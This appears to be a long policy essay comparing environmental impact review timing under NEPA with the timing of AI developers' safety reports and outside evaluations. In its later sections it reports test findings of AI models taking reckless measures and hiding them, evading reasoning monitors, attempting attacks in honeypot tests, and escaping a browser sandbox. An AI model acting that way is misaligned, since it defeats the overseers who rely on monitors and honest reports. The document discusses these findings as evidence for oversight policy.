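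A few very slow reviews raise the average. Agencies finished 118 of the statements within a year, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. In an earlier edition of the Council's figures, which JD Supra cites, a quarter of the statements took more than six years. The Council didn't subtract periods when work had stopped, so these figures overstate the time agencies spent on the analysis.

Estimates of length also vary. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a think tank, puts the average statement at more than 1,000 pages, while the Associated Press' *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025) cites a study that found nearly 600. Appendices may explain part of the difference. Critics often mention a 3,600-page statement on a Utah railway, but about 3,000 of those pages were supporting material and replies to comments.

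Lawsuits make reviews longer and add to delays. ACORE, a renewable energy trade group, says in its *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee* that agencies lengthen their reviews to make them "litigation-proof". In a Bloomberg Law article, lawyers who had represented a mining association blamed reviews and lawsuits for a 17-year delay at a gold mine in Alaska. The lawyers had an interest in making this argument, and the mine is a single, extreme case.

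In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for a full statement and one year for an assessment, with extensions possible. About 41% of the statements finished in 2024 took two years or less, but agencies had started many of them before the deadline existed. Congress also limited most statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, not counting appendices. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, at more than 190 pages, would exceed the ordinary limit.

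A release-day rule for AI would impose little of this burden. SB 53 requires no draft or public comments, and only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, so developers have less reason to write defensively against hundreds of possible opponents. They also finish most of their tests in days or weeks.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The steps between draft and decision came mostly from the Council's regulations. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Council to propose withdrawing them, and that February it issued an interim rule that did so. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the change permanent on 8 January 2026. A court also found in 2024 that the Council never had the power to issue binding rules, as Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains. According to the law firm Pillsbury,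 each agency's own procedures are now the main guide.

The change weakens *Metcalf*, because the court had relied on a regulation that required agencies to start reviews "at the earliest possible time". The act still requires a statement to accompany a proposal. This is a reason to put the deadline for AI safety reports in statute, as California did, so that no agency can withdraw it.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the case about the Utah railway, the Supreme Court also made environmental impact statements harder to challenge. A lower court had cancelled the project's approval because the statement didn't fully analyse the extra oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. All eight justices who took part disagreed with the lower court. Five held that judges should give agencies "substantial deference" and that an agency needn't study the effects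 of separate projects. They called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025).

An AI developer could use that argument to leave out what other people do with its model, even though helping someone else make a weapon is one of the main dangers SB 53 covers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's separate opinion suits AI better. She asked whether the railway board could act on the information, and concluded that it had no power to refuse a line because of the oil the line would carry. A developer, however, can refuse to launch a model, or add safeguards, because of what users might do with it.

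The majority added that a project can go ahead despite a deficient statement unless there is reason to believe a fuller one might have led the agency to reject the project. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to proceed even when a court finds an error. The same test would excuse most late AI safety reports, since a developer could nearly always claim it would have launched anyway.

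Congress has gone further with a bill that the House passed on 1 December and sent to the president, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). Opponents would have 150 days to sue. Courts generally couldn't cancel approvals or halt projects over NEPA violations and would instead send the matter back to the agency, according to The Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026). A late environmental impact statement would therefore seldom stop a project.

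### Could one statement cover a family of models?

Agencies can save work through *tiering*. An agency planning twenty solar farms in one desert might write one broad statement about the whole programme, then a short one about each site. It can rely on the broad statement for five years without further review unless circumstances change substantially. The Senate permitting bill, as introduced in September, would extend that to ten years, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026).

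Under NEPA, tiering puts the broad document first so that the short ones can refer to it. Google's 2025 plan for a fuller report "once per model family" resembles tiering in reverse, with the short model card published first. The order matters more than the number of documents, because early readers of the card had no fuller report to fill its gaps.

If the broad report came out with the first model, tiering would suit a family of models for the same reasons as shelf registration, with the same limits on reusing old test results. Five years would be far too long, though, because a broad report from late 2021 would predate ChatGPT.

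A supplement updates an environmental impact statement when facts change. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), a case about a dam, the Supreme Court held that an agency must issue one if it still has major action to take and new information shows significant effects the agency hadn't already considered. Agencies issued final supplements for 106 actions between 2019 and 2024.

This rule would work well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers but poorly for one with published weights. After publishing the weights, the developer has no major action left to take, so it would not have to issue a supplement, even though people running their own copies might badly need one. An AI rule should therefore require updates for as long as people are using the model.

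### Did reporting early change decisions?

Supporters and opponents of NEPA disagree about whether reviews improve decisions. In the 2025 Associated Press article, Bruce Westerman, the Republican who chairs the House Natural Resources Committee, calls the process a "bureaucratic bottleneck". Jared Huffman, the committee's senior Democrat, defends it as a way to prevent expensive mistakes. Complaints about delay come from clean-energy developers as well as the fossil-fuel industry, and clean-energy developers also backed the 2026 bill, according to the Associated Press' *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026).

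The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends the law, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service report that found little data to show otherwise. The Council's figures give this some support, since agencies took a median of 2.8 months to announce a decision after finishing the statement, when the rules required them to wait only 30 days. But the time spent after a review doesn't show whether the review itself took too long. Large, disputed projects might be slow under any system, so a long review doesn't prove that the review caused the delay.

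The evidence that early reports change decisions comes mostly from individual cases. At Sandy Butte, the regional forester approved the resort but ordered measures to limit the harm to deer and air quality that the statement had predicted. After the draft assessment of the Makah hunt, the new contract confined hunting to the open ocean, apparently to spare the whales that spend the summer near the coast. In both cases, the agency attached conditions to a plan it still supported, and NOAA might have done so without a draft.

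*Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an article in the Texas Law Review, counts eighteen NEPA cases at the Supreme Court, all of which the environmental side lost. That record shows how little the Court thinks the act requires. It doesn't measure how often agencies change a plan before anyone sues, which researchers could study by comparing draft statements with final decisions across many projects. They couldn't do the same for AI launches, because developers don't usually publish a draft before they decide.

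## Should the report come out before release day?

A few developers have described a model's dangers before most people could use it. Their experience can help in choosing among four possible reporting rules. The first would require developers to publish the full report days or weeks before release. The second would require them to give a regulator a confidential report early and publish on release day. The third would require them to publish everything on release day. The fourth would require a short report on release day and the full one by a fixed later date.

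### Four designs on one calendar

Heron, the invented model from the opening section, shows how the designs differ. Its executives had the test results on 20 March and opened the preview on 24 March. Suppose an early report must come 14 days before release and a late one may come up to 21 days after.

| Design | When the report comes out | When Heron comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Public report ahead | 20 March | 3 April |
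| Regulator ahead, public on the day | Regulator 20 March, public 3 April | 3 April |
| Everything on the day | 24 March | 24 March |
| Short report, then a full one | Short version 24 March, full version by 14 April | 24 March |

Either kind of advance notice would delay Heron by ten days, about a fifth of the time a typical leading model stays ahead.

Publishing the report before release gives the most people time to act. A bank's security team can fix known flaws, customers can plan their own filters, and critics can object while the developer can still change the launch. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code requires early publication, though SB 53 allows it. A developer could evade a rule requiring it by reporting on one version and launching another, or by giving hundreds of companies early access and calling them testers.

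If **a regulator gets the report first**, it can read details that would be dangerous to publish and start reviewing a draft while testing continues, which might shorten the wait. But early notice achieves little if the regulator can't act on it, and customers learn nothing before launch. A developer could also weaken the arrangement by sending a huge document at the last permitted moment, and outsiders wouldn't know. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive proposes a stronger version, in which qualified third parties must test models and a government agency can block or withdraw them, much as aircraft must pass inspection before they fly. The EU's regulator has no such approval step and can receive the report up to 15 business days after launch.

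**Publishing everything on release day** is a small burden if the developer starts writing early. California requires it, New York and Illinois will from January 2027, and Anthropic does it voluntarily. Customers can read the report before they adopt the model, but few will finish it before others start using the model. kuber.studio's *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026), a blogger's summary of one system card, appeared two days after the card did. A developer can most easily evade the requirement by publishing on time but leaving something out.

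**A short report followed by a full one** suits a developer that has finished testing but not writing. Customers get the risk ratings and the reasons for release immediately, while researchers wait for the methods. Google did roughly this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but without a fixed date for the full report. The risk is that the short report gets shorter and the full one misses its deadline, as clinical trial results usually did.

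### What did early readers learn?

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt in fluent prose. It announced the model in February but withheld the full version because of "safety and security concerns", as quoted by kuber.studio. It then released increasingly large versions, which researchers could study before the full release in November. By then, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but we can't tell from one case whether the wait prevented any harm.

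#### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model it had decided not to release generally. In testing, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners, mostly organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. Those partners were strictly speaking users, so for them the card came on release day. Everyone else could read about the model but not use it.

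A forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, singled out the card's passage about rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to complete a difficult task. Some earlier versions of the model seemingly hid that they had done this.

The episode changed at least one influential person's position. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", and he now considered the transparency laws his company had backed insufficient. The card probably wasn't the reason, since he runs the company and knew the results before anyone else. Anthropic had said it would use the card's findings in deciding how to release later models. It added safeguards on biology and cybersecurity to Fable 5.1, the general-use version of a later model in this class.

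#### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI came closest to publishing a full report ahead of release with GPT-5.6. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, when only a small group of trusted partners had the model. The public got the model 13 days later, along with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

The second card adds, near the top, that OpenAI was taking a "more conservative approach". Its cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models, and OpenAI acknowledged that they could get in the way of harmless users. The company had kept testing during the preview, so its own or its partners' findings may explain the caution better than readers' comments do.

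Early publication helps only if somebody checks the report, and critics made little use of the 13 days. The Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers applied to both cards, but Forlini didn't report it until 14 September, 80 days after the first card.

#### Path to Astra

OpenAI gave its longest warning for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, 27 days before rollout began, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It repeated the warning on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, two days before rollout.

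Security teams could learn a good deal from that last notice. OpenAI reported that Astra had built a complete attack on a hardened browser that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also told customers that new safety monitoring might interrupt legitimate work, and that only a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also prevent some useful defensive work.

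But the early notice was more flattering than the full report. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI presented monitoring of the model's written reasoning as one of its safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI disclosed in the system card that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try.

OpenAI also had to qualify one of the most reassuring results. Its "honeypot" tests tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and clarified how the test related to Astra's training. Readers who had relied on the early notice waited eight days for these additions.

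Nothing suggests that readers' reactions changed the launch. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development because of its own tests and the attack on Hugging Face. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got the model first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. The August notices may still have constrained OpenAI, since it could hardly have launched with ordinary safeguards after saying publicly that the model might be Critical.

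### What do government testers get?

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department, test some models for particular dangers before release. Developers give them access and can use the findings in their launch decisions, but neither body can veto a launch.

Anthropic gave unnamed government organisations access to Mythos Preview to test it for cyber risks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company says it used the results in its overall risk assessment.

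Little is public about how long such tests last. Anthropic's summary of the outside testing gives no duration. OpenAI wrote on 7 August that it "will work with" government agencies to test Astra, so the agencies had at most 27 days before rollout if they started after the announcement. The 30 days in the American executive order of June 2026 are also a maximum, so a developer could follow the order and grant much less time.

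Publication rules can keep an evaluator's findings from the public until after launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out the terms for outside evaluators of GPT-5. They needed OpenAI's permission to publish findings from their early access. After release, they could publish without it, but only about tests they ran independently on the released model. Government bodies may have negotiated different terms, but an evaluator bound by these couldn't warn customers before launch without OpenAI's permission, even if it thought the company was playing down a danger.

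Outside testers can publish by launch day if the developer lets them. METR posted a summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol tests on 26 June, the date of the preview card, and a summary of its Claude Opus 5.5 tests on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model. METR's longer reviews take more time. Anthropic issued a general risk report in August, and METR published reviews of two of the report's sections on 20 October and 5 November.

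### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for them. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. Apollo has an interest because it hopes to do this work, but the timing of the attack supports its argument. The attack also counts against relying on any waiting period before release, because staff may keep using a dangerous model inside the company while the public waits.

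Anthropic has gone furthest so far. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR this kind of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

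Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may object to in public. Newer evaluators get less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

These terms followed a dispute over editorial control. As recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

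OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. METR had already reported in October that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

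Financial ties could compromise the scheme. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie.

The right to publish affects the timing of reports more than the office space does. METR asked developers to allow timely publication but did not specify a deadline. A rule could set the same deadline for the evaluators' summary and the developer's report. METR has also tried separating reports from launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, whether or not a release was near. Such a report can cover the months of internal use before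 a launch, which a launch report covers too late.

### How can a report change without becoming a way to delay?

OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.6 show how a safety report can grow after its first version:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Preview card, with a promise to update it at general availability |
| 9 July | Updated card with a change log, on the day of public release |
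| 3 August | Added text on GPT-Red, an automated attacker used to test for prompt injection |
| 6 August | Separate card for changed versions of the models, on the day they launched |

OpenAI kept its June promise, and its *GPT-5.6 August Update* shows that it treated changed models as needing their own report. The addition of 3 August is harder to judge. It covers tests with what OpenAI calls its strongest automated attacker, and it appeared 25 days after the model's public release on 9 July. OpenAI published the results late if it had them by the release, but if it ran the tests afterwards, customers got new evidence as soon as the company was ready to share it. Only the date of the tests would settle this, and the addition doesn't give it.

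Some updates have a clear trigger. For example, OpenAI revised its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 24 April to describe the safeguards for API access. By autumn, the card's page on OpenAI's website also listed an addendum to the Astra card covering another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

Updates can also correct important errors. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. A rule that discouraged revisions would have left the broader claim uncorrected.

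A company can delay publishing results it already has by writing "to be updated" in their place. Google's promise of fuller results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had no deadline. A rule could prevent this by setting minimum contents for the first version, like those of the short supplement in a shelf system, and a due date for anything unfinished. The developer could then correct or extend the report at any time, as long as it dated each change and kept the old versions online.

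Outsiders can already check some of this. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* records dated changes to the GPT-5.5 card. One change it detected, on 2 August, only replaced a link to one research post with a link to another, so a tracker will record many trivial edits. But it can also catch an edit that a company leaves out of its own log.

### Would early reports do harm?

Attackers can learn from an early report what a model can do, but they can't use the model until release, while defenders can start work at once. The report should omit details of unfixed flaws whether it comes out early or on release day. When Astra used two previously unknown flaws in a test, OpenAI announced only that they existed and that it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

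If a developer published its report before release day, rivals would learn roughly when the model was coming, and one with a finished model might rush to release it first. This is a disadvantage for a developer that publishes early when others don't. If every developer had to publish 14 days before release, a rival could release first only if it had already published its own report.

Last-minute changes are a more serious problem. OpenAI added to its account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards between the preview card and the public release, so an early report can be out of date by launch. If every change restarted the wait between report and release, developers would have a reason not to fix faults they found in the final days. A better rule would restart the wait only for changes that make the model more capable or its safeguards weaker, and require an updated report for the rest. Developers and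 critics would sometimes disagree about which kind of change a developer had made.

The greatest risk of requiring the report before release is that developers could cut testing short, which would make the report worse. If Heron's developer had to publish 14 days before a 24 March launch, it would need its results by 10 March. Outside testers got access only on 9 March, so the company would have to start them earlier, postpone the launch or cut their work to a day. A company under commercial pressure might choose the last. A rule requiring advance publication therefore also needs to set a minimum period for outside testing.

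### Should riskier models wait longer?

OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that more dangerous models should get longer notice. The company gave weeks of public warning for its first Critical model, but waiting would achieve little for an update that barely changes a model's abilities. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds to fit a policy's purpose and revising them as the technology changes. If notice is meant to let defenders prepare, the wait should depend on how much new preparation they need for the model.

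The weakness of this approach is that developers measure the risk themselves. If a higher risk rating means a longer wait before release, a company has a reason to test less thoroughly or to stop before it finds something alarming. Embedded evaluators could reduce that temptation, provided they can report a disagreement over the rating before launch.

The case for publishing a safety report before release is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall published weights. Even so, some reports on these models have come out after release. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and METR published its account of reviewing the company's safety experiments on them on 23 October.

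A long wait for every open-weight model would be wasteful, though. Many are less capable than models people can already download, so delaying them protects nobody. The wait makes most sense when a developer plans to publish weights that would give the public a dangerous ability for the first time. Even then, it helps only if someone can act on the warning. A month's notice gives a software company time to patch its browser, but it does much less against a biological threat with no vaccine.
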